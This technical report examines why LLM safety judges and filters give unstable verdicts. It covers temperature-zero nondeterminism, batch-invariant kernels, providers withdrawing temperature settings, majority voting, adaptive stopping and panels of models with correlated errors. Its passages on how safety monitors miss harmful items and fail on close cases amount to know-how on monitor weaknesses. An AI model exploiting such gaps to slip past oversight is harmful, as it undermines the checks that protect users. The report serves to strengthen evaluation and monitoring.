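Most changes in wording do not change the verdict. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) compared how often the wording and the verdict changed by running a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 3,380 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, always with greedy decoding. Rane restarted the server between some runs and submitted the same questions in a different order in others. The table gives the share of questions on which two runs differed.

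| What differed between two runs | After a restart | After reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Any part of the text | 24.6% | 29.0% |
| The final answer | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| Whether the answer was right | 1.4% | 1.7% |

Long answers changed most. Reordering the questions changed whether the answer was right in about 6% of cases on competition mathematics, where the model could write up to 4,096 tokens, and in less than 0.5% on multiple-choice knowledge questions. Changes were also concentrated where the model had nearly chosen a different token. The tenth of questions with the smallest gaps between the two most likely tokens accounted for 70% of the changes that appeared when Rane switched on common speed features. But answer length alone predicted the changes almost as well, because long answers contain more near-ties.

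Average accuracy barely changed because about as many answers became right as became wrong, so comparing only the accuracy of two runs would have hidden the differences. Rane tested one small model on one consumer GPU, with questions that have definite answers, so the percentages will not carry over to safety verdicts. The pattern probably will, which suggests that a guard model that gives a one-word answer will be much steadier at temperature zero than a judge that writes a page of reasoning.

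### Repairing the arithmetic

A kernel is a program that carries out a single operation on a GPU, such as a matrix multiplication. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels for the three kinds of operation that involve long sums, so that each sum keeps the same order whatever the batch size. One of the three is attention, the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens. Ordinary software might divide 1,000 stored tokens into four pieces of 250 to occupy four cores, and into a different number of pieces when the load changes. The new kernel always divides them into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, so the load no longer affects the order. With these "batch-invariant" kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

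Rane repeated the whole experiment with batch-invariant kernels. Neither restarting the server nor reordering the questions changed a single token in any of the 3,380 answers. The speed features, which had changed between 1.5% and 1.8% of outcomes with ordinary kernels, no longer changed anything either.

The repair slows the model somewhat. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short completions from an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. The ordinary software took 26 seconds, the first repeatable version took 55, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42. In November 2026, Rane measured a slowdown of about 4%, but that figure is rough because other jobs were using the same GPU. The two tests used different models and hardware, but the slowdown seems to be much smaller now than in the first version.

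Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can apply the fix. Rane used a setting in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, another such program. Customers of a commercial service cannot access the kernels, so only the provider can apply the fix. Even then, results are guaranteed to repeat only on the same combination of hardware and software. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU or software version may give a different result, although it will give that result every time.

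This repeatability is useful, but it can hide close cases from an operator. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) reports that some models, when judging which of two answers was safer, changed their vote between runs at temperature zero. The paper attributes the changes partly to the serving software, but notes that such small noise can reverse a vote only if the judge rates the two answers almost equally. The changed vote may therefore reflect that the answers are about equally safe. Repeatable arithmetic would settle such a vote without giving any better reason for it, and would remove a sign that the case was close. An operator who can read the label's probability loses nothing, because the probability shows directly how close the case was. Repeatability clearly helps with audits and debugging, because a developer can reproduce a disputed verdict exactly and be sure that any change after an update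 comes from the update.

### Safety judges that were meant to be deterministic

Many developers still treat temperature zero as a guarantee of deterministic output. *ToolFailBench* (2026), a set of 1,000 tasks that tests how models use software tools, fixed the random seed for providers that support one. Anthropic offers no seed, so the paper describes its Claude runs as "deterministic through temperature=0 only". A seed would not have guaranteed identical outputs either, because it only controls random sampling, and greedy decoding at temperature zero does not sample.

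Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, tested the assumption on aisev, an open-source safety evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool uses a judge to pass or fail each answer, and these verdicts may determine whether a developer can release a system. Aisev sent the judge neither a temperature nor a seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0 without notice. Items near the boundary switched between pass and fail across identical runs. On the worst items, verdicts disagreed in up to about half of 20 runs.

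Setting the temperature to zero reduced the variation in verdicts but did not eliminate it. Tamba made 690 calls across two providers, three model tiers and five sampling configurations. One or two of the seven borderline items still got mixed verdicts, even when Tamba forced greedy decoding by restricting each draw to the most likely token.

The result shows that a safety judge can flip under greedy decoding, but it can't be used to estimate how often, because there were only seven items and they were borderline cases, where instability is most likely. Even if the seven were a random sample of borderline items, two flips out of seven would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 4% and 71%. The finding about the missing setting is more useful in practice, because any developer can check for the same omission. Tamba recommends that evaluation tools report, alongside the scores,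 how often the judge gives different verdicts on the same item.

### Models that no longer take a temperature

Commercial providers have begun to withdraw the temperature setting. Tamba reports that Anthropic has dropped it for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Google's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite says that both models ignore temperature and two related settings that restrict the draw to the most likely tokens (top-p and top-k). The guide also says that the change applies to all later Gemini releases, and that future generations will return an error if a request contains any of the three settings. Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026), in *Beyond Unit Tests*, found that the versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini they used required a temperature of at least 1.

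Hajizada and colleagues had OpenAI models mark the same homework from 23 students five times. GPT-4.1, which allows temperature zero, gave 15 students the same total every time, and the other eight totals varied by at most one point. GPT-5 gave only three students the same total every time, and one student's total varied by five points. Each total adds up the marks for many questions, so a single changed mark is enough to alter it. They advise against using models without low-temperature support for marking unless a developer adds stability checks and human review. That advice seems reasonable, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of temperature, because GPT-5 also reasons before it answers, which gives each run more opportunities to diverge.

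Whether a provider rejects the old temperature setting or ignores it matters a great deal. Rejection produces an error, which a developer will notice in the first test after switching models. In a running filter, that error can do serious harm if nobody has planned for it. After the switch, a program that lets messages through when the filter fails would admit every harmful message, and one that blocks messages when the filter fails would block every harmless one.

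If a model ignores the temperature setting without raising an error, the filter keeps producing verdicts. The developer's records still show a temperature of zero, but the model samples at whatever temperature the provider has chosen. If the previous model used greedy decoding, verdicts on close cases may become much less stable as soon as the new model replaces it. The developer may not notice for a long time, since average accuracy can stay the same while individual verdicts change.

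The same uncertainty affects published research. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three models each mark 15 answers from a mock Thai bar examination three times at temperature zero. They measured agreement between the runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa.

| Judge | Agreement between runs (alpha) | Average standard deviation of an answer's score, out of 10 |
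|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 0.998 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.945 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.877 | 0.39 |

It is uncertain whether all three models in the table used the temperature setting, so the wide differences in repeatability between providers may not be differences at temperature zero. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro probably used it, because they came out before the changes that Tamba and Google describe. The first models in GPT-5.4 Pro's family required a temperature of at least 1. If GPT-5.4 Pro did too, its lower figure reflects ordinary sampling, and the comparison with Claude is unfair.

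Akarajaradwong and colleagues also used a wider panel of judges through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. The panel included Claude 4.7 Opus "at temperature 0", a setting that, according to Tamba, this model no longer supports. The model still returned scores, possibly because the setting was dropped before the request reached it.

Three runs are also too few to catch most rare changes. An item whose result differs in eight of 1,000 runs, as Feynman's birthplace did, has only a 2.4% chance of varying across three runs. High agreement over three runs therefore shows that a judge is fairly steady, but not that it is deterministic.

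*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* raises a similar question. It used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 to mark physics work, with the temperature set to zero in the main runs. Temperature had a tiny effect in the pilot test, which could mean either that the judge was steady or that the model ignored the setting. The Claude and Gemini models again predate the withdrawals, so GPT-5.2 is the most doubtful case.

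A developer can test whether a provider applies the temperature setting. If the model gives one-word verdicts, the developer can send it a borderline item 20 times at temperature zero. An item with a vote share of 0.6 at T = 1 would get 20 identical verdicts by chance only about once in 27,000 attempts, so 20 identical verdicts on an item known to be borderline are good evidence of greedy decoding. If the model writes longer text, the developer can request the same short essay several times and compare the openings. The texts about Feynman agreed for 102 tokens at temperature zero, whereas texts sampled at T = 1 would usually diverge within a sentence or two. Hidden reasoning complicates the second test, because differences in the reasoning can change the visible text from its first word.

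### Controls that remain

An open-weight model on the operator's own hardware offers the most control. The operator can choose greedy decoding, switch on batch-invariant kernels, and read the label's probability. With repeatable arithmetic, a fixed seed makes even sampled verdicts reproducible, which helps if greedy decoding works badly for the model. In *ToolFailBench*, the reasoning model QwQ-32B got stuck repeating itself in 34 of 1,000 runs at temperature zero, compared with 22 at a higher temperature. The difference could be chance, but a judge that gets stuck may never reach a verdict, so repetition is worth checking for.

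On some models without a temperature setting, a developer can still choose how much the model reasons. Google offers levels from minimal to high and, for speed, recommends minimal for high-volume classification with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Less reasoning may also make verdicts more stable, since short answers in Rane's experiment changed far less often than long ones. But the short and long answers were to different questions, so the experiment didn't test how the amount of reasoning affects answers to the same question. Less reasoning could also make verdicts less accurate, so a developer should compare stability and accuracy at each level.

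Google suggests writing explicit rules into the instructions to make outputs more deterministic. When the rules cover an item, they can widen the gap in probability between two labels. The model still samples, however, and verdicts on items that the rules don't cover will remain unstable.

A developer should also fix the version of the model, so that an automatic upgrade does not change the verdicts. This gives only partial protection with a commercial service, because the provider may still change the hardware or the number format behind the same model name. Rane found that storing the model's intermediate results in 8 bits instead of 16 changed whether the answer was right on 3.4% of questions, about twice as many as reordering did. Compared with one ordinary run, 63 answers became right and 61 became wrong, so accuracy hardly changed. Batch-invariant kernels did not remove these changes,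 because the less precise numbers consistently lead to different answers.

To detect a change of this kind, a developer can keep a fixed set of test items and rerun it after every update. Ordinary nondeterminism will change some verdicts even without an update, so the comparison needs a baseline. Rane found that one pair of identical restarts differed on 25 questions and another on 62. When the pair with the fewest differences served as the baseline, an automatic check rejected a configuration that had not changed. Rane therefore recommends at least three runs of the old system, some with the items in a different order. With batch-invariant kernels, one run is enough, and any difference must come from the update.

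Any model can be run repeatedly on the same input, even if it returns no probabilities and has no temperature setting. *Safer or Luckier?* recommends averaging repeated runs for judges whose verdicts vary at temperature zero. Extra runs at temperature zero may often return the same answer and add little. With a model that always samples, close cases will produce differing verdicts in fewer runs.

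## Repeated votes from one model

In repeated voting, a program runs one model several times on the same item with the same settings and keeps the most common verdict. If the verdicts are scores, it takes their mean or median instead.

### What a majority does to one item

Suppose that k runs are independent, that k is odd, and that each run gives the correct verdict with probability p, the item's vote share. The majority is correct when more than half of the runs are:

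P(majority correct) = Σ C(k, j) × p^j × (1−p)^(k−j), summed over j from (k+1)/2 to k

C(k, j) is the number of ways to pick j runs out of k. With three votes at p = 0.7, all three runs are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78% of the time.

| Vote share of the correct verdict | 3 votes | 5 votes | 11 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
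| 0.9 | 97% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.7 | 78% | 84% | 92% | over 99% |
| 0.6 | 65% | 68% | 75% | 98% |
| 0.51 | 51% | 52% | 53% | 58% |
| 0.4 | 35% | 32% | 25% | 2% |

Taking the majority of five votes raises the chance of labelling an item correctly from 70% to 84%, but lowers it to 32% if a single vote is correct only 40% of the time. An odd number of votes avoids ties between two labels. If the program breaks ties at random, four votes are exactly as accurate as three.

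A majority vote over a few runs still leaves a good deal of instability. At p = 0.7, two single runs disagree 42% of the time, and two separate five-vote majorities disagree 27% of the time.

The formula applies to one item at a time, so a developer who puts a model's average accuracy into it can get the wrong answer. Three models can each be right on 70% of runs and still respond differently to voting. The first has a vote share of 0.7 on every item, so five votes raise its accuracy to 84%. The second is always right on 70% of items and always wrong on the rest, so five votes leave its accuracy at 70%. The third is always right on half the items and has a vote share of 0.4 on the other half, so five votes lower its accuracy to 66%.

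Haldar and Hockenmaier's summary-checking experiment shows how much this matters in practice, because it had only two labels and compared single runs with the majority vote of three runs. The values in the last column below come from applying the formula as if every item had the same vote share.

| Model | Single run | Majority of three | Majority of three, if all items were alike |
|---|---|---|---|
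| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 89.0% |

The actual gains were 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points, much smaller than the formula gives for identical items. Qwen3 had the largest shortfall, and its runs also agreed with one another the most. Most of its errors were probably the same on every run, so more votes would not have removed them.

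### Why voting needs variation

Voting and lowering the temperature have much the same effect on a guard model that answers with a single token. If one run at T = 1 has a 0.4 chance of giving the correct verdict, taking the majority of five votes lowers that chance to 0.32, and halving the temperature lowers it to 0.31. Matching a temperature of 0.2 would take about 35 votes. Greedy decoding gives the result of a very large vote in a single run, so voting is an inefficient substitute here and makes sense mainly when the operator can't change the temperature.

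With greedy decoding and repeatable arithmetic, all k verdicts are identical and the vote adds nothing. Sampling at a temperature above zero makes the verdicts vary, but more variation is not always better. For example, an item with a vote share of 0.70 at T = 1 has a share of only 0.60 at T = 2. A majority vote over five runs at T = 2 then returns the item's more common label with probability 0.69, slightly below the 0.70 of a single run at T = 1.

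When a judge reasons before its verdict, a large vote can disagree with greedy decoding, because the vote counts verdicts from many lines of reasoning while greedy decoding follows only one. For the judge with three possible openings, a large vote at T = 1 would return "unsafe", although greedy decoding always returned "safe". Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced this kind of voting for language models in 2023 and called it self-consistency. They sampled several chains of reasoning for each problem and took the most common final answer. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, credit the method with substantial gains in accuracy on reasoning tasks.

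### Averaging a judge's scores

Lail and Markham of Composo AI tested voting and temperature together on 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2, a test set for judges. Each example has a question and four answers, one of them correct. The judge wrote a short explanation and a score from 1 to 10 for each answer separately, and it passed if the correct answer had the highest mean score. Ties counted as errors. The main judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with its built-in reasoning switched off.

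| | One call | Eight calls |
|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 72.5% | 77.1% |
| T = 1 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

A single call scored between 71% and 73% at all four temperatures tested, so temperature alone made almost no difference. Averaging eight calls raised the score at every temperature, with the largest gain at T = 1. The gain at T = 0 also confirms that the judge was not deterministic at that setting.

Much of the improvement may come from the rule about ties. Whole-number scores often tie, but averaging eight of them makes ties rare. The results at T = 1 divide as follows, with the last row calculated by subtraction.

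| | One call | Eight calls |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer has the highest score | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Tie | 20.4% | 4.5% |
| Wrong answer has the highest score | 7.9% | 14.0% |

Ties fell by 15.9 points, while correct results rose by 9.8 points and outright errors by 6.1, so in net terms the whole gain came from ties that the extra calls resolved. If every tie was between the correct answer and one rival, tossing a coin would have raised the score for one call to 81.9% and the score for eight calls to 83.8%, and averaging would account for only about two points of the gain. This is the extreme case, because a coin toss would help less if some ties involved three or four answers or left out the correct one. The published figures do not show how often that happened.

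Ties probably also explain why a higher temperature helped. At T = 0, all eight calls will often return the same whole number, so tied answers stay tied. At T = 1, the scores vary and their means separate. A filter that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" has no comparable ties when the number of votes is odd, so a developer should not expect eight votes to add ten points to its accuracy. The gains of one to three points in the summary-checking experiment are a better guide.

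For judges that do give scores, averaging k independent scores reduces the standard deviation by a factor of √k. In the sycophancy test by Bohacek and colleagues, single scores at T = 1 had a standard deviation of about 1.0, so averaging five would reduce it to about 0.45. Halving that would take 20 scores in total.

### Safety examples, small models and cost

RewardBench 2 includes 441 safety examples, in which a good answer refuses a harmful request appropriately. On these, eight calls raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 87.3% to 92.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 84.2% to 88.0%. With a single call, GPT-5.4 reached 90.6% when the prompt included an extra sentence telling the judge to focus on refusals and dangerous content. The sentence gave about two-thirds of the benefit of eight calls and added about 10% to the price of one. Using both measures raised accuracy to 93.2%. Each figure has a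 margin of error of about three points, so it is uncertain which measure helps more. The task also differs from filtering, because the judge had to pick the best of four answers rather than decide whether a single text was dangerous.

Smaller models gained more from voting. The table gives accuracy over all categories at T = 1, and the cost of eight calls relative to one call to GPT-5.4.

| Judge | One call | Three calls | Eight calls | Relative cost of eight calls |
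|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 78.4% | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 74.8% | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 65.4% | 71.4% | 0.4 |

Eight calls cost only five times as much as one because the provider charges for the prompt once when a program requests several outputs together. Three calls achieved about two-thirds or more of the gain. Eight calls to the mini model cost slightly more than one call to GPT-5.4 but were considerably more accurate, both overall and on the safety examples (92.8% against 87.3%).

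More votes did not make the small model equivalent to the large one. The mini model and GPT-5.4 picked the same answer in 65.1% of examples with one call each and 78.7% with eight, by which point agreement had nearly levelled off. Lail and Markham cannot tell whether the remaining disagreement is noise or is lasting, with each model settling on its own preferred answer.

### When wrong answers scatter

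With more than two possible answers, a vote can be right even if most runs are wrong. In *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe this with two numbers for each question. Bewilderment, η, is the share of runs that give a wrong answer other than the most common wrong answer. Deceptiveness, δ, is the share of the remaining runs that give the most common wrong answer instead of the correct one. A single run is then correct with probability (1−η)(1−δ). They prove that a large enough vote is almost certain to be right if δ is below 0.5, and almost certain to be wrong if δ is above 0.5.

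Suppose a triage model chooses among five levels of urgency. It gives the correct level on 30% of runs, one particular wrong level on 20%, and each of the other three equally often on the remaining 50%. Bewilderment (η) is 0.5 and deceptiveness (δ) is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. A single run is usually wrong, but a large vote is almost always right because each run is more likely to give the correct level than any particular wrong one. With only two labels, there are no other wrong answers, so η is zero and δ is 1−p. The rule then reduces to whether p is above 0.5.

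Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues report, without giving figures, that changing the temperature altered the variety of the votes but rarely the final answer. They suggest that temperature changes η but not δ. That explanation fails for a verdict that depends on one token, because with two labels η is always zero, and lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 moves a δ of 0.4 to 0.31. But δ stays on the same side of 0.5, so a large vote gives the same answer at every temperature, which fits what they observed. If the model reasons before giving its verdict, the majority verdict may itself change with temperature, as it did for the judge with three openings.

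They also tested voting on a task in which Llama 3 8B, at T = 1, had to extract three findings from 500 clinical reports about heart patients. Accuracy stayed at 94% for the heart's pumping capacity. It rose from 85% to 89% for the narrowing of a valve and from 70% to 74% for leakage through it.

Two studies by one researcher provide some evidence for raising the temperature before a vote, though neither tests safety. In *A Simple Ensemble Strategy for LLM Inference*, Niimi (2025) had models guess the star ratings of 1,000 restaurant reviews from their text. The median of five runs of Llama 3 8B matched the rating 77.8% of the time, compared with 74.9% for a single run and 77.9% for one run of the 70B model. The five runs took less than half as long as the 70B model's single run, and their typical error was smaller (0.42 stars, against 0.52). However, each rating was a single token, and the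 comparison did not include greedy decoding, which might have produced much of the same gain in one run.

In *Stable LLM Ensemble*, Niimi (2025) repeated the task with Llama 3.1 8B at two temperatures. Niimi put a different sample review in the prompt for each of the five runs, either picking it at random or choosing it to represent one cluster of similar reviews.

| Sample reviews | Temperature | Average single run | Median of five runs |
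|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.8 | 70.7% | 73.5% |
| Random | 1.5 | 66.2% | 71.8% |
| Representative | 0.8 | 70.7% | 71.4% |
| Representative | 1.5 | 61.0% | 76.2% |

Single runs became less accurate at the higher temperature with both kinds of sample. The median of the five runs improved only with representative samples, even though one of those runs was right just 27.5% of the time. Niimi concludes that voting benefits from high temperature when the samples are well chosen. The evidence is weak because it comes from one set of five prompts for each kind of sample. The runs differed in their prompts as well as their random draws, so the result is little evidence of what happens when an identical request is repeated.

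### Judging again or generating again

When a safety filter classifies a user's message, the message is fixed and only the verdict can vary. In a safety test of a chatbot, both the chatbot's answer and the judge's verdict on a given answer can vary between runs. Judging a saved answer five times averages out only the variation in the judge's verdicts.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They tried several methods of training a small reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B, to respond more safely, including GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. They tested the results on 200 harmful requests, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. The table shows how the share of unsafe responses after GRPO training differed from that of the original model.

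| Test | Difference from the original model |
|---|---|
| One greedy response per request, first run | +3.0 points |
| One greedy response per request, second run | −5.5 points |
| The second run's responses, five judgements each | −4.5 points |
| Eight new responses per request at T = 0.6 | −0.2 points |

The judge's five judgements were unanimous in 98.67% of cases, and taking their majority changed the difference by only one point. Generating the responses again changed it by 8.5 points and reversed its sign. A researcher with only the second run could have judged every response five times, found almost perfect agreement, and wrongly concluded that GRPO had made the model safer. The test with eight responses per request detected no effect.

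The first two runs used greedy decoding with the same recorded settings, yet at most one response in 100 was identical in both. Latif and colleagues found that the texts typically matched for several hundred characters and then diverged, as expected from small differences in the server's arithmetic.

They also show how far more responses can help. Let rᵢ be the probability that a new response to request i gets the verdict "unsafe". If each request gets K responses, the variance of a request's average is

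Var(rᵢ) + (1/K) × mean of rᵢ(1−rᵢ)

The second term comes from chance in generation and shrinks as K grows. The first term reflects real differences between requests, and only a larger set of requests reduces its effect on the overall rate. Using the same requests for two models makes their comparison more precise, because requests that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other.

A developer should average the verdicts on repeated responses rather than take a majority vote. If a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in three out of ten responses to a prompt, a majority vote counts the prompt as refused, but three in ten users who send it still receive the instructions. Detecting rarer failures takes many responses. A failure that occurs in 1% of responses has a 5% chance of appearing in a sample of five and a 63% chance of appearing in a sample of 100. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in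 Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) drew 100 responses for each combination of model, prompt and temperature, and found that tests with few samples substantially underestimated the risk.

Repeated judging also doesn't change how strict a judge is. In a separate check, Latif and colleagues had Claude Haiku, Claude Opus and a GPT model judge a shared set of responses. Each model's repeated judgements agreed closely, with a kappa between 0.89 and 0.96, but agreement between pairs of models was only 0.56 to 0.73. Haiku marked about 23% of the responses unsafe and Opus 11%, and extra votes from either model would have produced much the same figure.

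### How many votes, and when to stop

Yagubyan estimated how many votes a judge needs by drawing smaller samples from the 50 runs on each question. On average, 11 votes gave the same majority as all 50 with 95% probability, and questions with high variance needed 15. Larsen reached 95% agreement with a 20-run majority using three samples per request. Both studies measured how many votes it takes to reproduce the model's own majority, which may be incorrect.

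They also depend on how many items in the test are close. By the majority formula, finding the more common verdict with 95% probability takes 15 votes if the model splits 70 to 30, about 65 if it splits 60 to 40, and about 270 if it splits 55 to 45. A fixed number of votes is therefore more than easy items need and too few for the closest ones.

Adaptive stopping sets the number of runs separately for each item. In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026) sample one answer at a time and calculate a Bayes factor for how strongly the answers so far indicate that the leading one is the model's true majority. They stop when the Bayes factor passes a chosen threshold or when they reach a maximum number of runs.

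Consider a simplified version with two labels, in which all vote shares are equally likely at the start and the program stops at odds of 15 to 1 in favour of the leading label. If the first three votes agree, the odds are exactly 15 to 1 and the program stops. If they split two to one, the odds are only 2.2 to 1 and it continues. With one dissenting vote, it stops once the leading label has five votes, and with two, once it has seven. The program can still stop too early. If the model gives the label "unsafe" on 60% of runs, the first three votes will all be "safe" about 6% of the time.

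On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, Komiyama and colleagues found that adaptive sampling from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was as accurate with an average of three samples as with a fixed ten, and an average of about ten matched a fixed 100. Computation fell by less than the number of samples, because the problems on which the program stopped early often had short answers. They did not test safety verdicts. The method may save even more on a filter whose traffic is mostly harmless and easy to classify, though three runs on every easy message would still take more computation than the single run most filters use now.

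Taking more samples makes the vote more likely to match the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. On a set of competition problems from 2025, gpt-oss-20b was right on about 76% of single runs and 85% of five-run votes. With unlimited runs per vote it would reach 90%, because its most common answer is wrong on the remaining problems. A safety filter that stops sampling once there is a clear majority would stop soonest on the harmful messages that the model almost always classifies as safe. Messages that reach the maximum number of runs without a clear majority are easier to handle, because the program can pass them to a person.

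Lail and Markham had less success with a related approach. They ran the mini model eight times on each answer and used the spread of its scores to decide how many times to call GPT-5.4. When limited to an average of two GPT-5.4 calls, the method scored 74.9% on a held-out part of the test at 1.6 times the baseline cost. Eight calls to the mini model alone scored 79.2% on the full test at 1.2 times the baseline cost. The spread of the scores only weakly predicted which judgements were wrong.

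## Panels of different models and prompts

A panel collects verdicts on the same item from several different models and combines them. Unlike repeated voting, it can correct an error that one model keeps making. Suppose the message about the neighbour's dog is unsafe under the operator's policy, but one model labels it safe on 90% of runs. If two other models each label it unsafe on 90% of runs, and each of the three models votes once, the majority is right 83% of the time.

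The vote fails if the other models make the same mistake, and language models often do, since developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods.

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues proposed panels of judges in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits them with showing that panels of smaller models could outperform single large judges on six datasets. Kohli adds that they compared the panel with the average judge, which is easier to beat than the best one. An operator choosing between a panel and a single model would normally consider the best model available.

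### How overlapping errors affect a vote

Suppose three models each choose between two labels, get 10% of items wrong, and never change their own verdict when an item is repeated. The accuracy of their majority vote depends on which items each model gets wrong.

| Where the errors fall | Correlation between errors (r) | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same item | −0.11 | 100% |
| Independently | 0 | 97% |
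| All three models wrong on 5% of items, and each alone on another 5% | 0.44 | 95% |
| Each pair of models wrong together on a different 5% of items | 0.44 | 85% |
| Always on the same items | 1 | 90% |

The value r is the correlation between two models' errors across the same items, with each wrong answer scored 1 and each right answer scored 0.

If k votes each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their mean is

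Var(mean) = (σ²/k) × (1 + (k−1)r)

The variance of the sum contains k terms of σ² and k(k−1) terms of rσ², and dividing by k² gives the formula. Independent votes would have a variance of σ²/k, so the panel is worth

effective votes = k / (1 + (k−1)r)

Five models with r = 0.6 are worth about 1.5 independent ones. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/r, or about 1.7.

The formula describes variance, not the majority's accuracy. The two rows with r = 0.44 both have 1.6 effective votes, but the majority is right on 95% of items in one and 85% in the other, where it is less accurate than every individual member.

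Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that with three or more models, the correlations between pairs cannot determine how often all the models fail together. If that rate is β, the accuracy of any vote is at most 1−β, because a vote can't choose a correct answer that no model gave. Accuracy can be much lower than this limit, as in the 85% row, where at least one model is right on every item. Chen found that 67 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of maths problems, while a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%.

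### How similar models' errors are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. They compared 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

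Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. On Helm, sharing a company was associated with about 2 percentage points more agreement, and each standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model with about 5.5 points more. This measure, which counts agreement when both models are wrong, can't be used for a filter with two labels, because two wrong models must then give the same label. The operator needs to know how often the models are wrong on the same items.

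Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA that also works with two labels:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models give the same answer if each samples its answer from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the level that two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. Two models that are each right on 90% of two-label items would agree on 82% by chance. If they agree on 90%, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44, the same as r in this case.

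Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate models tended to make mistakes that were more alike. This is a problem for panels, because an operator would most like to combine the strongest models.

Later studies of commercial models also found strongly correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. At 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Forecasting differs from classification, however, because a surprising event can make every reasonable forecast wrong.

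Kohli's test is closer to the uses discussed here. Nine judges from seven developers each labelled 1,000 items in each of four tasks. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses, and in RewardBench the better of two answers.

| Task | Mean r | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge |
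|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Kohli picked the best judge using the same labels that measured its accuracy, which slightly overstates that accuracy, but the 6.5-point gap on SNLI is too large to be mainly luck. All nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 9% of them.

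Some of these errors may be defensible, because the correct label in the first three tasks was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed. But on the MNLI items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 barely changed the correlation, but asking the judges to reason first increased it to 0.46.

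### Choosing models that fail differently

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's test, two judges from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44 on MNLI, compared with an average of 0.39 for judges from different companies. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why even a clear drop in correlation may achieve little. They studied how often two models accept the same false claim, and their formula applies equally to harmful items that two filters miss. If the miss rates are m₁ and m₂, then

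share missed by both = m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1−m₁) × m₂(1−m₂))

Suppose two filters each miss 30% of harmful items and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Then 16.6% of harmful items will get past both. Replacing one filter with an equally accurate but less similar one, so that the correlation falls to 0.26, reduces this to 14.5%. Replacing it instead with a more accurate filter that misses only 20%, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 12.6%.

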